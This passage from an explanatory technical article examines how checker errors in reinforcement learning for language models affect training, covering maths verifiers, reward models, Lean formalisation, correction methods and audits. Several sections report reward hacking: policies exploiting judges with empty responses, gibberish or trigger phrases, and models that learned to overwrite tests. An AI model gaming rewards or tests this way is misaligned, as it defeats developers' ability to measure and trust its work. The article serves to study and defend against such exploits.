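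Even formal proof doesn't remove the mismatch. Lean is a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, so the kernel is about as sound as software gets at checking formal statements. But somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement. For instance, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a translator who forgets this can turn a false claim into a provable one. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them.

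Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. The issues included trivially true statements, which inflate scores, and statements that could not be proved, which lower them. Another system they describe uses a language model to translate each answer into a formal statement before the proof begins. Only 84.5 per cent of the answers that system accepts are correct. Rule-based maths checkers do much better on this measure without using proofs.

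### A reward model that mostly rejects

Learned reward models don't always err towards acceptance, either. El Mansouri and colleagues tested two maths reward models on about 750 correct and 750 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0 per cent of the wrong solutions and rejected 39.2 per cent of the correct ones. The other, built on Llama-3.1-8B, accepted 21.6 per cent of the wrong solutions and rejected 32.4 per cent of the correct ones.

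AceMath's errors are therefore as one-sided as those of a rule-based checker, and its FNR is several times higher than the Hugging Face checker's on maths problems. A learned reward model produces a score, so its error rates depend on the cut-off the developer chooses for accepting an answer. A stricter cut-off generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, so the developer partly controls which kind of error is more common.

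Gupta and Joshi point out that the wrong solutions in this measurement were artificially corrupted versions of other solutions. A policy under training might write more convincing mistakes. The 2.0 per cent also corresponds to only about 15 accepted solutions, and the rate would be the same whether or not they had anything in common. If not, the policy has little to learn from them, but if they share a phrase or a layout, it could learn to produce that in every response.

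### Direction of error or ease of discovery

A checker might resist hacking because it rarely accepts wrong answers, or because the policy can't find and repeat the wrong answers that the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi favour the second explanation. They conclude that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can reproduce it. They also conclude that whether a checker mostly accepts wrong answers or mostly rejects correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it.

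Only the first explanation has a proof. If a checker never accepts an answer that lacks the intended property, a policy's reward can't exceed its accuracy. But few checkers meet that condition exactly, and the number of false positives is a poor predictor of how much they harm training. Zhang's tests accepted many wrong programs but did little damage, while Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier looked accurate before it was used in training but ended up rewarding gibberish.

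Chance affects whether a policy discovers a judge's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs that used the same kind of policy and the same language-model judge but different random seeds. Five runs collapsed on MATH, mostly into empty responses within about 170 steps, and the other five didn't. The judge's weaknesses were the same in all ten runs, so the direction of its errors can't explain the difference.

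Prior exposure to hacking also matters. In a programming environment where models could overwrite the tests, two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Six models were first trained on example solutions, of which only 1.2 per cent contained hacking. Two of those six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. True performance only levelled off in the two models that learned to hack without examples.

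Rare exploits are less of a threat to a checker because training seldom samples them. Huang and colleagues' policies generated 8,192 responses per batch. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses would turn up in a little over half of the batches, and if it is the only accepted response in its group of eight, it gets the largest possible advantage. An exploit that appears once in a hundred million responses would take about 12,000 batches on average to turn up.

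A graded score may remove some of this protection. With a reward of 1 or 0, the policy gets no reward from an exploit until it happens to produce a complete one. If a score rises slightly with each extra citation, the policy can approach the exploit in small steps and be rewarded for each. In *Better Call Reward*, citations and jargon were almost absent before training, but some responses contained a lot of both by the end. This is a reason to expect learned reward models to be easier to hack than verifiers that output only 1 or 0, even at similar error rates, but none of these studies compares graded and binary versions of the same score.

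Rule-based maths checkers usually have both protections. They accept few wrong answers, and they read only the contents of a box, which limits what the policy can try. Their good record therefore doesn't show which protection matters more. The exceptions are more informative. Egashira and colleagues' checkers were simple programs, but policies exploited those with an easily triggered error. xVerify is a language model with some false positives, yet the policy didn't exploit them in the one reported training run.

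## Accepting more correct answers without accepting wrong ones

Rule-based maths checkers are hard to game partly because they accept so few answers. Making a checker accept more answers may therefore make it easier for the policy to exploit. Some repairs avoid this by leaving the checker alone and changing the prompt or the training update, but they have their own drawbacks.

### More rules and stated formats

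The safest fix is a rule that removes meaningless differences between answers. In Xin's tests, math-verify's LaTeX configuration accepted about 80 per cent of equivalent rewrites, and it would have accepted almost 99 per cent if it had handled all spaces and punctuation correctly. Such a rule would not accept any wrong answers, as long as it kept the commas and spaces that separate one number from the next.

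Many other rules are safe for some problems but not for others. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the response lists the same four pairs of numbers as the key, including (6, 3) and (9, 3), but in a different order. A checker can ignore the order of the pairs, but if it also ignores the order within each pair, it will accept (3, 6) for (6, 3). In another example, the response has p(x) and the key has P(x). Ignoring capitals fixes that, but it could make the checker accept a wrong answer to a genetics question, where A and a are different versions of a gene.

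Rounding is harder still to handle. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% as correct when the key has 1.27%. To accept it, a numerical rule would need a tolerance of more than 2%, over 200 times the tolerance that let off-by-one answers through in Xin's audit. Whether 1.3% deserves a reward depends on the precision the question asks for, which a rule that only compares two numbers can't account for. Before adding a rule, a developer should test it on deliberately wrong answers as well as the correct ones it is meant to recover.

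The developer can also leave the checker's rules unchanged and tell the model to answer in a form the checker can parse, such as a fraction in lowest terms. A model that follows this instruction won't lose reward for writing a correct answer as a decimal, and the checker stays as strict as before.

But training then makes the requested form a habit. In the problem about seven islands, the policy would learn to answer 448/15625, and the finished model might give the same answer to a user who would rather read "about 3 per cent". Nobody seems to have measured how far such habits carry over to other prompts. It makes sense to ask for a form that readers would want anyway. Specifying a format also helps little with questions whose answer is a sentence, such as the one about the two clocks.

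### A second checker for rejected answers

Language models can read many forms of answer that rules can't, but they are poor replacements for rules. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a language model as the only checker, the trained model solved 16.4 per cent of benchmark problems within eight attempts, compared with 23.2 per cent before training and 27.7 per cent after training with rules. It is safer to keep the rules and use the language model to check only the answers they reject.

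Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a model that judges answers, from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is small enough to run throughout training. They collected 638,000 examples, each with a problem, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict from larger language models. Many came from their audit of rejected responses. To cover more kinds of false negative, they also had a 72-billion-parameter model create some by changing the LaTeX, rounding numbers or rewriting expressions. They then trained TinyV on 159,000 of the examples, half of which had correct answers.

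TinyV reads the problem, the reference answer and the content of the box, and outputs only "True" or "False". Xu and colleagues also tried a version that wrote an analysis first, but it was too slow. TinyV adds about 6 per cent to the training time, whereas the hybrid checker that Huang and colleagues tested added 25.7 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi.

No one has reported TinyV's false positive rate, though it could matter. Some of the training examples treat rounded answers as correct. The training data is also split evenly between correct and wrong answers, which may lead TinyV to accept too many, because most of the answers that rules reject really are wrong.

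A hypothetical example shows the tradeoff of adding a second checker. Suppose a policy generates 1,000 responses, 600 of them correct, and the rules accept 516 correct responses and no wrong ones. The second checker is run on the 484 rejected responses, of which 84 are correct. If it has a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.79 on these, it recovers about 50 correct responses and accepts about 13 wrong ones.

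| | Rules alone | Rules and second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 516 | 566 |
| Wrong responses accepted | 0 | 13 |
| FNR | 14% | 5.7% |
| FPR | 0% | 3.3% |
| J | 0.86 | 0.91 |

If the errors were random, this would be a clear improvement, because J rises. But suppose the 13 wrong responses share a phrase that makes the second checker accept anything. The checkers then accept every response with the phrase and about 57 per cent of the others. Under the cruder training method described earlier, the odds of the phrase appearing are multiplied by 1.74 each round. If accuracy on the other responses doesn't change, the phrase spreads from 1.3 per cent of responses to 77 per cent in ten rounds. The 50 recovered answers can't do comparable damage, because they are correct.

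If only 100 of the 1,000 responses were correct, the same second checker would recover about 8 correct responses and accept about 29 wrong ones. J would not change, but most of the extra rewards would go to wrong answers. A team that trains on hard problems should therefore not rely on precision measured on easy ones.

Developers can try to harden the second checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a language-model judge on strings it had wrongly accepted. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found strings that hardened judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.

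Gupta and Joshi also describe a method that uses the learned model even less often. A process reward model scores a group of responses only when the ordinary checker has rejected all of them. This avoided the hacking that occurred when the same kind of model provided the entire reward.

### Why a much better checker may add little

xVerify is far more accurate than math-verify at judging a fixed set of answers. As a reward, however, it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points over math-verify, according to Gupta and Joshi.

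One likely reason is that the policy adapts. Gupta and Joshi note that policies trained with math-verify learned to box their answers, which let the checker parse them. A test on fixed answers counts every unboxed answer as an error, but during training the policy stops producing them, so the more accurate checker has fewer mistakes to fix.

A judge's accuracy on fixed answers still matters when it is low. In another study in the survey, judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a policy worse, while those that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Above 92 per cent, a few more points of accuracy may matter less than whether the policy can exploit the remaining errors.

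### Correcting the update

If a team knows how often its checker errs, it can try to compensate in the training algorithm. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections, both of which assume random errors. The backward correction solves the earlier formula, expected reward = FPR + J × r*, for the oracle reward r*:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

With an FNR of 0.15 and an FPR of 0.025, J is 0.825, so an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.18 and a rejected one gets −0.03. A correct response has an 85 per cent chance of acceptance, so its corrected reward averages 1, and a wrong response's averages 0, as intended. But the method needs both error rates, and dividing by a small J magnifies chance variation. At a J of 0.2, changing one verdict moves the corrected reward by 5.

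The forward correction needs only the FNR. Each response's contribution to the update gets a weight:

accepted: FNR
rejected: FNR − 1

With an FNR of 0.15, the weights are +0.15 for accepted responses and −0.85 for rejected ones. The average weight is 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0 for a correct response and −J for a wrong one. The policy therefore learns by moving away from wrong answers, which leaves more probability for correct ones. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected update is J times the error-free one. The FPR affects only the size of the update, so the method doesn't require an estimate of the FPR.

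To estimate the FNR during training, they send a random tenth of the rejected responses to TinyV and multiply the number it accepts by ten. This gives an estimate of the false negatives, F, and then

estimated FNR = F / (F + responses the rules accepted)

The formula assumes that any response the rules accept is correct. Each new estimate has a weight of 10 per cent in a running average, so the figure can follow changes in the policy.

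In the example with 1,000 responses, the second checker would recheck about 48 of the 484 rejected ones and accept about 6. The estimated FNR would be roughly 11 per cent, but the true figure is 14. The estimate is too low because the second checker wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts.

In one of Cai and colleagues' runs, TinyV accepted 27 per cent of the rejected responses it saw. If the rules rejected 70 per cent of all responses, these figures would imply a false negative rate of 39 per cent, several times what Huang and colleagues measured on the same dataset. Cai and colleagues' rules may have been cruder, or TinyV may have accepted many wrong answers.

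### What the corrections can and can't fix

When J is positive, random errors shorten the average update without changing its direction. The backward correction restores the original length. The forward correction is equivalent to subtracting the constant 1 − FNR from every reward. Neither correction identifies which correct answers the checker rejected.

GRPO subtracts the group mean from the rewards and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any shift or rescaling and so would cancel both corrections. In the latest version of their paper, Cai and colleagues skip this normalisation and use the corrected values directly. In an earlier version, they normalised the forward weights and still reported gains. By the argument in the later version, that procedure was almost identical to uncorrected training, so those gains need another explanation.

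The reported benefits are nevertheless large when Cai and colleagues add errors themselves. In one test, the false negatives depended on the format of the answer and the FPR was 0.2. Without correction, the policy's score fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6. With the backward correction it reached 31.2, and with the forward correction 31.9. (Gupta and Joshi give 31.2 against 20.4 for this comparison, which doesn't match the latest tables.) The corrections also prevented the collapse on ARC-Challenge mentioned earlier, leaving Llama-3.2-3B at about 74, its score before training.

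The formulas alone can't easily explain gains of this size. The corrected runs differ from the ordinary GRPO baseline in their normalisation as well as in their use of error rates. The forward correction also worked about equally well when Cai and colleagues gave it an FNR somewhat above or below the true one, which would make sense if much of the benefit came from dropping the normalisation. A run with noisy rewards, no normalisation and an arbitrary constant would help to separate the effect of dropping the normalisation from that of using the error rates.

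With real checkers, models trained with the forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher on the first attempt than models trained with rules alone. With eight attempts per problem, the correction did better than rules alone for two of the four models and slightly worse for the other two. Using TinyV only to restore rejected rewards, without the correction, did worse than rules alone for three of the four models. This result seems to conflict with the gains Xu and colleagues found, but in the run with published counts, TinyV changed the verdict on only about 2 per cent of responses.

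El Mansouri and colleagues applied a similar correction to learned reward models, after estimating both error rates on a labelled set of solutions. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics. However, the error rates came from a fixed set, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

The corrections fail in principle when errors follow a pattern. In the earlier group of three correct fractions, three correct decimals and two wrong answers, the checker rejects every decimal, so the FNR is 0.5. The forward correction gives each fraction +0.5 and each decimal and wrong answer −0.5. The six correct responses average zero, as the theory requires, but the update still penalises a correct decimal as much as a wrong answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend also improving the checker when its errors depend on style.

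The forward correction may make training worse when the checker rejects every correct response in a group. GRPO makes no update from a group of eight responses that all score zero. Without the normalisation, the forward correction gives all eight the same negative weight, so a policy that always answers 84/13 where the key has 6.46 learns to avoid 84/13. It might then try rounding or move to a wrong answer.

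The method also fails when answer keys are wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's labels, which came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. When a problem's key contains the policy's usual mistake, J is negative, and a correction based on the average error rate can't reverse the sign for that problem alone. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

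### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

The VeriFree method removes the checker. The policy first writes its reasoning. The training program then calculates the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning, and uses this probability as the reward.

If a problem has only one acceptable string as its answer, VeriFree gives the same reward on average as exact matching. When a policy has a 70 per cent chance of writing the reference answer after some reasoning, an exact-match checker gives an average reward of 0.7, and VeriFree gives 0.7 directly. VeriFree's reward therefore doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to write, and there is no language-model judge for the policy to exploit.

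But VeriFree also has the false negatives of exact matching. Suppose the key is 3/8, and the policy would write 3/8 half the time and 0.375 nearly all the rest of the time. Its answer is almost always right, yet its reward is only 0.5, and it can raise the reward by no longer using decimals. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to the key helped only slightly.

Long answers cause another difficulty, because the probability of a whole string is the product of its token probabilities. If the policy gives nine tokens of a ten-token reference answer a probability of 0.9 each and the remaining token 0.01, the product is about 0.004. One unexpected synonym could cause this. A related method, RLPR, uses the average token probability instead, which is 0.81 in this example.

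On general questions, RLPR's reward agreed with human labels much better than the checkers did. Gupta and Joshi report an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90 for RLPR, 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. For a checker with only two verdicts, it equals (1 + J)/2, so the rule-based verifier's J is about 0.22.

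RLPR still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases because their wording differs from the answer key's. Its reward is also a graded score, which a policy might be able to raise in small steps without answering better. Gupta and Joshi add that the same method gets different results in different papers because the papers use different graders, so comparing two such methods is fair only if the same grader scores both.

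### Measuring the checker on the policy's own answers

Gupta and Joshi recommend that training teams report the checker's false negative and false positive rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and at the end of training. The rates need to be measured twice because the policy's answers change during training. In one study they cite, the share of wrong responses accepted by a verifier without a reference answer rose from 32 to 83 per cent as the model writing them got stronger. That study did not involve reinforcement learning, and checkers with an answer key may be more stable.

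An audit has to include accepted responses as well as rejected ones. In the example with 1,000 responses, a team using rules alone might label 200 of the 484 rejected responses by hand and find that 35 are correct, which suggests about 85 false negatives among all 484. If the accepted responses are all correct, the FNR is about 14 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 18 per cent.

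If the team also labels 200 of the 516 accepted responses and finds no mistakes, about 1.5 per cent of the accepted responses could still be wrong, which would be an FPR of about 2 per cent. Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare exploit, so the team should also test the checker with empty answers, stray symbols and other strings that language-model judges have wrongly accepted. It should record the checker's version and settings too, since the error rates depend on them.

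An average FNR can hide problems whose correct answers the checker always rejects, so the team should break it down by problem and by answer form. A lower FNR at the end of training may mean only that the policy has dropped the forms the checker rejects. To find out, the team can save the labelled responses from the start of training and run the final checker on them. If it still rejects the same correct answers, the policy has changed and the checker hasn't improved.

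A higher FPR at the end may mean the policy has found an exploit. The team should compare it with the oracle reward, because a policy can keep using a trigger and still answer correctly. Some policies did this when Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty checker with an error-free one.
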